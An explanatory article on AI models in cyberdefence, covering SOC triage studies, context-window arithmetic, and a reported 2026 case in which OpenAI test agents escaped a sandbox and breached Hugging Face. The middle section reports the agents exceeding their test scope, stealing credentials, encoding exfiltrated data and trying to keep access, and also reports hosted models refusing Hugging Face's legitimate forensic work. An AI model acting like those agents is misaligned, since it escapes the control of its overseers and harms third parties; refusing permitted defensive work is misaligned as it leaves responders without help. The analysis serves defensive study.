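# Cyberdefence with AI models: context windows, refusals and access

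## What do defenders use AI models for, and what limits them?

Cyberdefence means keeping intruders out of an organisation's computers, networks and data, and finding and removing those who get in. In larger organisations, this is the job of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems and handles alerts. These teams now use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read logs, explain suspicious code and work out what an intruder did. Attackers use such models too, and AI agents now carry out some intrusions, taking thousands of actions without a person directing each one.

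Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) write in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that SOC analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that only a negligible fraction are real compromises. To catch rare attacks, an organisation has to write broad detection rules, which also fire on ordinary work.

### Following one alert

Suppose a detection rule raises an alert one night because a laptop in the finance department keeps contacting an unfamiliar outside address. (The case is invented, but the steps are standard.) The traffic might be a program checking for updates, or it might be command and control (C2), the channel an attacker uses to send instructions to a compromised machine.

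*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes a tiered structure in which the alert goes first to a tier-1 analyst, often a junior one. The analyst triages the alert, either closing it or escalating it to more experienced colleagues. The analyst spends little time on the decision and much more on gathering the facts behind it.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two PhD students worked as tier-1 analysts at a university SOC and built an AI assistant for the job. Given a ticket number, the assistant looks up the outside address in threat-intelligence services, which keep records of known malicious addresses. It then searches the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the organisation, for the internal machine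 that made contact. That search returns only a network address, so the assistant looks up the machine's hardware identifier and hostname, and then its owner. It drafts a report with screenshots of what it found, and the analyst checks the report and decides.

The analysts reused the assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, though this doesn't prove that the reports were right. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, but this figure is uncertain because it relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work takes.

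Tsegai and colleagues tested whether a model can decide alone to close or escalate an alert. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM and gave AI agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. They tried five common ways of organising an agent, all with the same underlying model. The best of the five dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. The agents tended to treat a search that returned nothing as evidence that an alert was harmless. Having the model review its own verdict made the results worse. In one such design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

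Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict, another rules on the dispute, and dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, a large improvement, but it made more work for analysts by passing them 18.4% of all alerts, against 8.5 to 14.0% for the simpler designs. They tested it on the same alerts that had exposed the failures that inspired it, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of website scanning. The result may not hold for quieter attacks, such as an intruder on a finance laptop.

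Models seem to do better when they are given the evidence than when they have to find it. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms in two small sets of 100 and 35 alerts. The model received the relevant recorded traffic with each alert. The two tests used different data, so the comparison is only rough.

If the analyst escalates, a tier-2 investigator will want to know how the intruder got onto the laptop and what else they touched. A model can write the search queries, put events from different logs into one timeline and suggest where to look next. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen (2026) gave a model a menu of prepared database queries and a plain text search over network logs, reasoning that models cope badly with masses of raw log data. The model's verdicts were significantly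 more accurate with this workflow than without it.

The trail leads to an email attachment that ran a script, which its author scrambled to make it hard to read. Malware analysis means working out which files the script changes, which addresses it contacts and whether it steals passwords. A model can rewrite the script in readable form and explain it line by line. Analysts seem to want this kind of explanation most. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who sent GPT-4 3,090 queries. The largest group, 31%, concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they were looking at, and made the high-stakes decisions themselves.

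The team now knows enough to contain the intrusion. It cuts the laptop off from the network, blocks the outside address and resets the owner's passwords, partly with software that runs prepared sequences of steps. A model can help by listing the indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attacker such as addresses and file fingerprints, so that the team can search every other machine for them. It can also draft the incident report, but the draft needs checking. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors.

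The SOC decides how much a model may do beyond reading data. The university assistant had read-only tools, so a run that went wrong wasted an investigation but had no other effect.

The last step is hardening, which means closing the gap that let the intruder in. A model might draft a rule to detect the next such script, check the mail system's settings or search the company's own code for similar flaws. Investigation, containment and recovery make up incident response, and a model can now contribute to every stage. Over-reliance on models was a central concern among the 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

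### Agents, hosted models and open weights

The university assistant is an agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes out what information it still needs and calls a tool to get it. The result is added to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the model can write its report. The SOC's agent had a short list of lookups and a time limit. The newest models can run far longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes runs that last for days and a lead agent that coordinates hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

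Fable 5.2 is also a hosted model, which means that it runs on computers the provider controls or rents, and customers reach it over the internet under the provider's rules and monitoring. Anthropic's safeguards automatically pass many flagged cybersecurity queries to a less capable model, and the company retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Security teams can apply to have the safeguards adjusted.

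Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that make it work. Running such a model on infrastructure one controls is called self-hosting. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A model of that size needs a great deal of hardware, but smaller ones can run on much less. The university SOC ran its assistant on a desktop-sized Nvidia machine on its own premises, and no hostnames or names of staff and students left the network. A small model can also be good enough for some of this work. In Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned triage system, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.952 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, compared with 0.958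 for their main model.

A model with open weights can also be used as a hosted model. Moonshot releases its model's weights but also sells access to the model over the internet, and a security operations centre that uses it that way puts its evidence on someone else's servers.

### Tokens and context windows

Every lookup an agent makes adds text to the model's input. Models process text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb for Gemini models: a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

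Logs are more expensive than that. Here are three invented entries about the finance laptop:

```
2026-11-12T03:14:07.221Z fw01 ALLOW TCP 10.20.4.37:51544 -> 203.0.113.86:443 bytes=18422 rule=1187
2026-11-12T03:14:09.480Z dhcp02 LEASE 10.20.4.37 mac=3c:52:82:1f:a9:0e host=FIN-LT-0412
2026-11-12T03:15:07.219Z fw01 ALLOW TCP 10.20.4.37:51561 -> 203.0.113.86:443 bytes=18397 rule=1187
```

The first line takes more tokens than the 25 or so that the rule of thumb gives for its 98 characters. A model's vocabulary has single tokens for common words but few for strings like "51544" or "a9:0e", so it has to split them into several tokens. Splitting the line wherever letters, digits and punctuation meet gives 43 pieces, 14 of them from the timestamp. Real models split text in slightly different ways, but 40 tokens a line is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, a million tokens hold about 25,000 lines,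 which a firewall logging 100 connections a second writes in a little over four minutes.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one request, including the model's own output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, leaving 128,000 for the answer. A record that does not fit has no influence on the answer. The usual remedy is retrieval, which means searching a large store of records and giving the model only the parts that seem relevant. The university assistant did this each time it queried the SIEM.

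By late 2026 the leading models had context windows of about a million tokens. The figures below for Claude come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, and those for Gemini 4 come from AI Toolbox, a third-party guide. The figures for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4 come from the article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* and Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*.

| Model | Developer | Open weights? | Context window (tokens) |
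|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | 1,050,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Argon, Carbon | Google | No | 1,048,576 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Yes | about 1,000,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Yes | 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Google | Yes | 262,144 |

So a defender gives up little or no window size by choosing a large open-weight model. This is a recent change, as GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5, was limited to 200,000 tokens. Small models that run on modest hardware, such as Gemma, can still have much smaller windows. IntuitionLabs lists a variant of Alibaba's Qwen with a 10-million-token window. Filling a window also costs money. OpenAI doubles its input price for the whole request once a prompt to GPT-6 Astra passes 272,000 tokens.

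### Why defence looks like attack

The investigator pastes the script from the email attachment into a model and asks what it does, how it avoids detection and whether it would also work on the company's servers. A criminal who wanted to use the script would ask the same questions.

The dual-use problem affects most of a responder's daily work. Defenders have to inspect malware, reproduce exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and reconstruct hostile commands. Without context, this work "can look almost identical to an attack", write Milner and Weinberger of the security company Echo in an opinion piece, *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*. They argue that the difference is often who issues a command, which system they control and what authority they have, and the command itself may not show any of this.

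Attackers and defenders also use some of the same tools. Nearly all the attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' test came from someone trying many addresses on a website to see which exist, or scanning it for known flaws. Companies' own security testers do both, with permission.

An intruder can claim to be investigating an incident as easily as a responder can, and Milner and Weinberger accept that providers cannot take such claims at face value. Safeguards that judge requests mainly by their content will therefore block some legitimate work. In 2026, for example, a model refused to help the AI platform Hugging Face examine an intrusion.

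Defenders who want help from an AI model face three limits: how much evidence the model can read at once, what material the model and its provider will handle, and who may use which model under providers' rules and national law.

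## What happened when models refused to help during live attacks?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It said that when its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them. Outsiders can check much of its account of the attack against a report published later by the company whose models carried it out.

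### The intrusion

That company was OpenAI, which had not intended any attack. According to its technical report, OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit software flaws: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models got out of a closed test environment through an unknown flaw in one of its services. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test. To get them, they broke into Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, using login credentials they found exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

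The attack had a fairly limited effect on customers. The agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test, according to a Hugging Face summary reprinted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. They also read some records of searches on the dataset server. The attack affected the company's own systems more, partly because an old configuration error gave one stolen credential administrator rights. Those rights covered several internal groups of machines according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary of the company's findings, but only one group according to OpenAI's report.

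The full reconstruction, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), appeared on 27 July. An animated replay with almost the same title, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 recovered actions, which the company sorted into about 6,280 clusters. The actions span about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face says the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, in a passage quoted in Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. Much of the earlier activity took place elsewhere, as the agents prepared. The daily counts below come from noze.

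| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up command and control |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code with stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

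Saturday's figure works out at more than five actions a minute, kept up for 24 hours.

Hugging Face was lucky to have better evidence than most victims, who have to infer what an intruder did from the traces left on their own systems. The agents had used a machine at another company as a base, and the security team retrieved some of the agents' own logs from it while stopping the intrusion. The team then matched these logs against the records of Hugging Face's own platform.

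Even so, Hugging Face could not tell from the log who was behind the attack, and on 16 July it still did not know which model the attacker had used. It later described the intruder as a single agent in its summary, but OpenAI's records show that agents in several separate test runs passed credentials and tools to one another through an improvised message board.

### An alert that paged nobody

AI helped to catch the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model reads security telemetry, the records that computers and networks produce about their own activity, and separates real signals from the daily noise. The company says the correlation between several of these signals revealed the compromise.

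According to noze's account of the later timeline, detection went less well. Several layers of monitoring, including the company's SIEM, picked something up, but the alert's severity stayed too low and the signals were not connected while the attack was running.

These two accounts are hard to reconcile completely. They fit together best if the AI triage did link the signals, but too late, or without raising the severity enough to page anyone. Hugging Face's change to its alerting also suggests this, as a high-severity signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". The agents had broken in on a Saturday. Hugging Face wrote on the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so its response probably began on the Monday, when the recovered record ends.

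If that is right, the most damaging delay in the incident happened because a warning did not reach a person, which gave the agents a weekend inside the network. Neither a model that refused fewer requests nor a larger context window would have shortened it.

OpenAI missed warnings too. On 27 June, one of its monitoring tools raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of security test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the service that supplied the test environment with software. OpenAI took the service offline, added new restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the public internet the next day.

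OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the intruder out. Between those dates, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI, according to the chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### The blocked requests

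The refusals came at the next stage, when Hugging Face's team tried to find out what the agents had done. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) places this forensic work after the team had contained the intrusion, so the attack was not strictly live by then. Hugging Face has said nothing to suggest that a refusal kept the agents in its network for longer.

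The work was still urgent because an intruder who has copied passwords and access keys can use them to get back in until somebody revokes them. The team can't be sure it has revoked them all until it knows which ones the intruder took.

At one minute per action, one person would have needed about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the log's 17,613 actions by hand. A team of ten could have done it in about four days at the same rate, but a minute seems optimistic for making sense of a scrambled command.

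So the team turned to leading hosted models through the providers' commercial interfaces. The requests had to include large amounts of real attack material: the commands the agents had run, their exploit code, and traces of their command and control. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The blocked tasks included malware analysis and incident response, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

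Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not say whether the models themselves declined or whether a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers, intervened first. It reported no similar problem with the language model in its detection system, possibly because triage mostly involves ordinary telemetry, whereas the forensic work consisted almost entirely of an attacker's commands.

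The first disclosure named none of the models that refused. The later timeline named Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to noze and the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Neither source gives version numbers. Both models are made by Anthropic, so the models known to have refused came from a different company than the models that attacked. The first disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural, so other companies' models may also have refused.

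OpenAI's report corroborates the intrusion in detail, but the public evidence for the refusals comes from Hugging Face. Seeing the blocked requests would show whether the safeguards stopped every question about the log or only those that asked a model to explain working attack code.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves, before they need it.

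Tech.co reports that Anthropic followed up on the incident by checking whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and found that several Claude models had breached three companies during security tests. The follow-up doesn't address what a defender should do when Claude blocks a forensic request.

### An attacker without safeguards

Hugging Face called its experience an "asymmetry problem". It argued that no usage policy bound the attacker, while providers' safeguards slowed the defenders. At the time, it assumed that the attacker had either jailbroken a hosted model or used an open-weight model with no restrictions.

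Both guesses were wrong. OpenAI had left its usual cyber safeguards off for the test to measure the models' full capabilities, and the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that no customer could use. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, though this is the company's judgement of its own product.

The defenders faced an opponent with fewer restrictions than their own tools, but the difference came from a laboratory's test settings. Criminals can't normally get a provider's unreleased model with its safeguards off, so the case is weak evidence that ordinary attackers avoid the restrictions that slow defenders down. The evidence would have been much stronger if either of Hugging Face's first guesses had been correct.

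### Rebuilding the attack with GLM-5.2

After the refusals, the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The team ran a compressed version on its own infrastructure. This version stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. No outside provider screened the requests, so the team could give the model the attack material unaltered.

Hugging Face says a second benefit was that no attacker data, and none of the credentials in it, left its environment. That can only be true of the work on GLM-5.2, because the team had already sent requests full of attack material to outside providers, which have to receive a request before they can block it. Still, self-hosting kept most of the evidence in-house. If the hosted models had not refused, the company might have sent them a log full of working passwords.

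The team used analysis agents to go through the whole log, put the events in order, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The disclosure doesn't describe how the agents recognised decoys, but Hugging Face's own platform records would have helped, since a command that affected its servers should have left a trace in them too. GLM-5.2 also helped build an interface for people to go through the record. The case doesn't show whether the model's long context window mattered, because agents can also work through a log in pieces.

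Decoding was probably the most valuable step. The attacking agents had split up, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent, then passed it through ordinary public websites. All of it was in the logs, but nobody could read it. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets (passwords, keys and access tokens). After the team worked out the encoding with GLM-5.2 and reproduced the attackers' key, it recovered four times as many. It deciphered most, but not all, of the hidden material.

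A team that revoked only what the simple search found would have left three-quarters of those secrets working. Hugging Face had some protection against that because it had also begun replacing credentials more broadly as a precaution. It also seems to have responded quickly. Willison notes that when OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking Hugging Face credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation, Hugging Face replied that they were already revoked.

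Responders can't always avoid a refusal by stripping the attack code out of a log and asking a hosted model to summarise the rest. In this case, the decoding showed that the missing secrets were inside the attack code, so stripping it out would have removed them too.

Hugging Face says that its agents did "in hours what would usually take days" and so matched the attacker's speed. This is the company's own estimate. It did not time a second team working by hand, and it doesn't say how many people or hours the work took. Given the size of the log, that saving is plausible for the first pass, but the whole investigation took longer. On 16 July the company was still assessing whether the intruder had touched customer or partner data, and it published its full findings eleven days later. The claim about matching the attacker's speed also seems overstated, because the attacker's agents had been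 inside for more than two days before the team shut them out.

The estimate compares AI with manual work, so it doesn't measure the effect of the refusals. That would require knowing how long the team spent on the blocked requests and on getting GLM-5.2 running, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives neither figure. The effect may have been modest, since the team still finished in "hours" despite the switch. Claude might have done the work faster or better than GLM-5.2, but the refusals prevented that comparison. The disclosure also doesn't mention asking a provider to relax its safeguards, which might also have solved the problem.

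### The OpenCode breach

OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent that competes with Claude Code and Cursor. On Saturday 17 October 2026 it announced that attackers had broken into one of its older systems overnight. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says that the breach affected 1.4% of the users of Console, OpenCode's online platform. Some of those users stored API keys there. Anyone who holds an API key for a hosted model can use the model at the owner's expense. Poireault's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) lists those three companies' customers as the ones at risk. Developers soon reported unauthorised charges.

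OpenCode linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it takes a huge number of them. TechCrunch pointed out that stolen keys are useful for this in countries where access to American models is restricted. Sceptics replied that the breach was ordinary and that nobody had shown what the thieves used the keys for.

AI models also reportedly refused to continue helping OpenCode's responders partway through their work, until the team gained special access. If so, the case differs from Hugging Face's in a way that matters for planning. A team that is refused on its first request can look for another model straight away, but a team that loses its model halfway through has already built its investigation around it and may have to start again with another. The solutions also differed, as OpenCode reportedly got its provider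 to grant access, while Hugging Face moved to a model it could use without anyone's permission.

But the evidence for this is thin. By the time of Bot Mutiny's report on 20 October, OpenCode had not explained how the attackers got in, how it had stored the keys or how far the misuse went. To judge the refusals, an outsider would need to know what the team asked for, which models declined and how long the special access took to arrive. The refusals did not long delay the most urgent job, which was warning users. OpenCode said that it had emailed every affected user the morning after the breach and told them to revoke their keys and create new ones.

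Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can block a real victim's own investigation. Even combined with OpenCode's, it doesn't show how often this happens. Security teams have little reason to publish a post when a model simply answers their questions, so public cases will tend to be the ones where something went wrong.

Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because hosting open-weight models is a large part of its business, and its engineers could deploy one during an investigation. Its advice to keep such a model ready is reasonable, but it also serves the company's commercial interests. A hospital or a small manufacturer with the same 17,613 actions to explain might have had no second model to use. A refusal could then have meant days of reading by hand, or never finding three-quarters of the stolen secrets.

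## Why might a defender need a larger context window than an attacker?

Hugging Face's security team had to make sense of 17,613 actions, most of which had achieved nothing. An attacking agent never has to read a record like that. It only needs to know what it has just tried and what it might try next. This contrast is the basis of an argument that defenders need large context windows more than attackers do:

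1. AI makes each attempt at an intrusion cheap, so attackers make many.
2. Most attempts fail, and the few that matter lie among the failures.
3. An attacking agent needs only its local state, meaning the system in front of it, its latest results and the credentials it holds. A defender has to link events across many systems and several days.
4. So a defender gains more than an attacker from a model that can take in a lot of evidence at once.

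If the argument is right, a defender choosing a model should care a lot about the size of its context window, perhaps more than about small differences in ability.

### Do the premises hold?

There is fairly good evidence that attack attempts are cheap. The Schneier on Security essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI reduces the skill, cost and time needed to find and exploit flaws. Pensar's *You Will Be Outspent on Tokens* (2026) collects some prices, including the roughly $20,000 Anthropic spent on 1,000 runs of its Mythos Preview model to look for a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, or about $20 a run.

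Whole intrusions cost more. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens, which Pensar, a company that sells AI security testing, prices at $3,500 to $5,000. An attacker also pays for the failed attempts, so each successful takeover would cost roughly $12,000 to $17,000. Pensar thinks this is too much for most attackers but not for a well-funded group with a valuable target. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so attacking a real one would probably cost more.

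Hugging Face found that most of the actions against it "went nowhere" but that together they opened a workable path, Fortune (2026) reports. Failed actions also leave traces, so each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. If each action independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a serious alert, 17,613 actions would set off at least one 83% of the time. Several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools picked something up.

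The claim about local state is weaker. In findings excerpted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says that each of the agents' short-lived working environments started from scratch. The attack continued anyway, which suggests that a single agent needed little memory. But the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). So the attackers also had to link a lot of information, which they did by sharing notes, and defenders' agents could do the same.

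The claim about defenders is better supported than the claim about attackers. Hugging Face says defenders had to "correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agents kept trying new paths.

Even so, these premises don't quite show that a defender needs a larger window. They show that a defender has to read more in total, but a larger window only helps a defender who has to read more at once. Somebody adding up thousands of receipts only needs to see the current receipt and the running total. A large window helps when the meaning of one record depends on another record far away in the logs. For example, a login with a valid password on Sunday looks ordinary until the reader knows that somebody stole the password on Saturday.

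### How many windows does the log fill?

A rough estimate of how often such records would end up in separate readings depends on the assumed number of tokens per action. A bare command with a timestamp might take 50 tokens, a command with a short result 150, and a command with a long output or a block of encoded text 1,000.

| Tokens per action | Tokens in 17,613 actions | Windows of 200,000 | Windows of 1,000,000 |
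|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 million | 5 | 1 |
| 150 | 2.6 million | 14 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 17.6 million | 89 | 18 |

Real windows hold a little less evidence than this. With GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens, the 18 windows become 20.

In the middle row, if the successful attack consisted of five steps scattered at random through the log, each of the last four would have a one in three chance of falling in the same window as the first. All five would share a window only once in 81 times (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). With fourteen windows of 200,000 tokens, they would do so about once in 38,000 times. Five steps is also few compared with the 32 in the AI Security Institute's exercise.

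If the log averages 50 tokens per action, a million-token window holds all of it, and the defender doesn't need a larger one. Because the need depends so heavily on how many tokens each action takes to record, a defender should measure some real logs before deciding how much to pay for a larger window.

The random scattering is unrealistic, though, and it makes small windows look worse than they are. Each step of an intrusion uses something the previous step produced, and an automated attacker has little reason to wait before using it. The Hugging Face agents carried out 44% of their recorded actions on one day, Saturday 11 July. According to noze, they took full control of a server at 19:53 that day, joined the company's internal network at 21:23 and gained administrator rights over several groups of machines at 22:43.

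These three steps took 170 minutes. If the agents spread Saturday's 7,677 actions evenly over the day, about 900 fell in that period. At 150 tokens each, those actions come to 136,000 tokens, which fit in a 200,000-token window. The agents were probably busier than average that evening, but even at seven times the average rate, the whole period would fit in a million-token window.

A defender can also make the readings overlap. Five readings of a million tokens, starting half a million tokens apart, cover the 2.6-million-token log. Any chain of steps that spans less than half a million tokens then appears complete in at least one reading. This takes two more readings than splitting the log into three, which is little extra work to avoid cutting such a chain in half.

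Overlapping doesn't help with links that span days. The agents set up their command and control on Thursday, collected credentials on Saturday and used them on Sunday. A patient attacker could also space the steps out on purpose. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on a Schneier blog post, points out that spreading a signal over time is an easy way to hide it. Waiting is risky for the attacker, because stolen credentials may expire. Hugging Face lists short-lived credentials among its defensive priorities, and these would also force an attacker to carry out the steps closer together.

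The calculation also uses an unusually convenient log, in which all 17,613 entries came from the attacker. Most defenders have to find the attacker's actions among everyone else's. A firewall that logs 100 connections a second would have written about 39 million lines between the first and last recorded actions of the attack. At 40 tokens a line, that is 1.6 billion tokens, or enough to fill about 1,550 one-million-token windows. Expanding the window from 200,000 tokens to a million makes little difference at that scale. A large window becomes useful only after something else has picked out the suspicious records.

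### Code and configuration

A defender can apply the same reasoning to an organisation's software and settings. noze attributes much of the damage at Hugging Face to three ordinary mistakes: an account with far more rights than it needed, a signing key that a compromised program could read, and a network key left where the agents could pick it up. Someone reviewing the settings one file at a time might have rated each mistake minor. The danger came from their combination, which a model is more likely to notice if it reads the access rules, network settings and code together.

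However, much of the search for single flaws evidently works file by file. Louis Nyffenegger (2026), the founder of the training company PentesterLab, describes how Anthropic found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities with a simple loop that gave a model every source file of a project in turn, asked for an exploitable flaw and then had a second pass check the result. A large window should matter most for flaws that come from the way files or systems interact. Even then, a million tokens hold only about 100,000 lines of code, at roughly ten tokens a line, and large companies have many times that.

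PentesterLab also points out that modern exploits are chains of flaws. An attacker might need one flaw to take control of a program, another to escape its restricted environment and a third to take control of the whole machine. If the defender fixes any one of them, the chain fails. So a defender can prevent the attack without seeing the whole chain or even knowing it exists.

Once an intruder has been inside, responders need to trace every machine the intruder reached and every password the intruder took. The case for a large context window is therefore stronger in incident response than in hardening.

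### Miessler's forecast

The best-known argument that context favours defenders predates today's large context windows. In *Who Will AI Help More—Attackers or Defenders?*, Miessler (2023) argued that "context wins": the side that can see the most about a target, and keep it all in mind, will find its weaknesses first.

Miessler, a security writer, used "context" to mean knowledge of an organisation's networks, applications, users and policies, including which systems matter most. That is broader than the number of tokens a model can read. An organisation could supply this knowledge through the model's context window, but it could also keep it in a database and look things up. Miessler's position therefore supports the claim that defenders benefit from knowing more, and only indirectly the claim that they need larger windows.

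He predicted that attackers would benefit first because they could automate attacks using public information, while defenders did not yet have AI with information about their environment. He expected the attackers' advantage to last three to five years, and much longer for less advanced teams. After that, defenders would gain the advantage because their AI would have up-to-date internal information that attackers lacked.

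Miessler published this forecast on 21 July 2023, so the predicted change falls between July 2026 and July 2028. Schneier on Security's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* (2025) quoted it more than two years later, adding "I agree". Readers who count from that post would wrongly place the change between late 2028 and late 2030.

Hugging Face shut the agents out eight days before the earliest date Miessler predicted. Although the company already used AI to read its security telemetry, the agents were inside its network for a weekend. One incident can't refute a forecast with a two-year range, but it suggests that even a technically strong company had not reached the stage Miessler described.

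In September 2026 Miessler added a note to the original post, saying that attackers' biggest advantage is now the bureaucracy defenders work within. In 2023 he had blamed the technology, which could not yet handle the complexity of a whole company. If the obstacle is now approvals and meetings, larger context windows will do little to remove it.

Other writers still expect a similar sequence. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's August 2026 article *AI in Cyber Conflict* is subtitled "Short-term Offensive Opportunities, Long-term Defensive Advantage". That long-term advantage may never reach everyone. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software with few security staff. These organisations could face many more attacks if AI replaces the human labour that now limits attackers, and they are badly placed to build the kind of system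 Miessler has in mind.

Miessler also did not say which measurement would show that defenders had overtaken attackers, so it is unclear what would confirm the forecast. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes possible changes in the balance between attack and defence as "both significant and difficult to measure".

### What each side can see

One objection to the original argument is that defenders already have the source code, configuration and history of their systems, while attackers have to guess. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine asymmetries that favour defenders, including their ability to observe their own networks and decide how to arrange them, and nine that favour attackers.

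Some evidence suggests that inside knowledge helps AI models a lot. The security vendor Aikido looked at 1,000 AI-run tests of real systems. Tests with full access to the source code found seven times as many critical problems as tests with partial access, according to a summary on daily.dev. An outside attacker would know even less than the testers with partial access, so the insider's advantage could be larger. But Aikido has a commercial interest in the result, and finding more problems doesn't necessarily mean finding more that an attacker would use.

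Pensar makes a related point about cost. A model that is told where a company keeps its valuable data and which parts of its code are oldest searches less, so it uses fewer tokens. This weakens the case for very large windows, because a defender with good inside knowledge can choose well what the model reads and manage with a smaller window.

The advantage also shrinks during an intrusion. The agents at Hugging Face downloaded private code and spent a day exploring the internal network, and by the end they had much of the information an insider would have. Attackers don't have to guess about open-source software, because anyone can read its code.

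PentesterLab added another reason for optimism on 31 March 2026. Teams that develop exploits for sale work in secrecy, often on networks with no internet connection, so they can't send their work to a hosted model and have to use open-weight models on their own machines. Nyffenegger argued that this left them with smaller context windows and weaker reasoning, while defenders could use the best hosted models on their own code.

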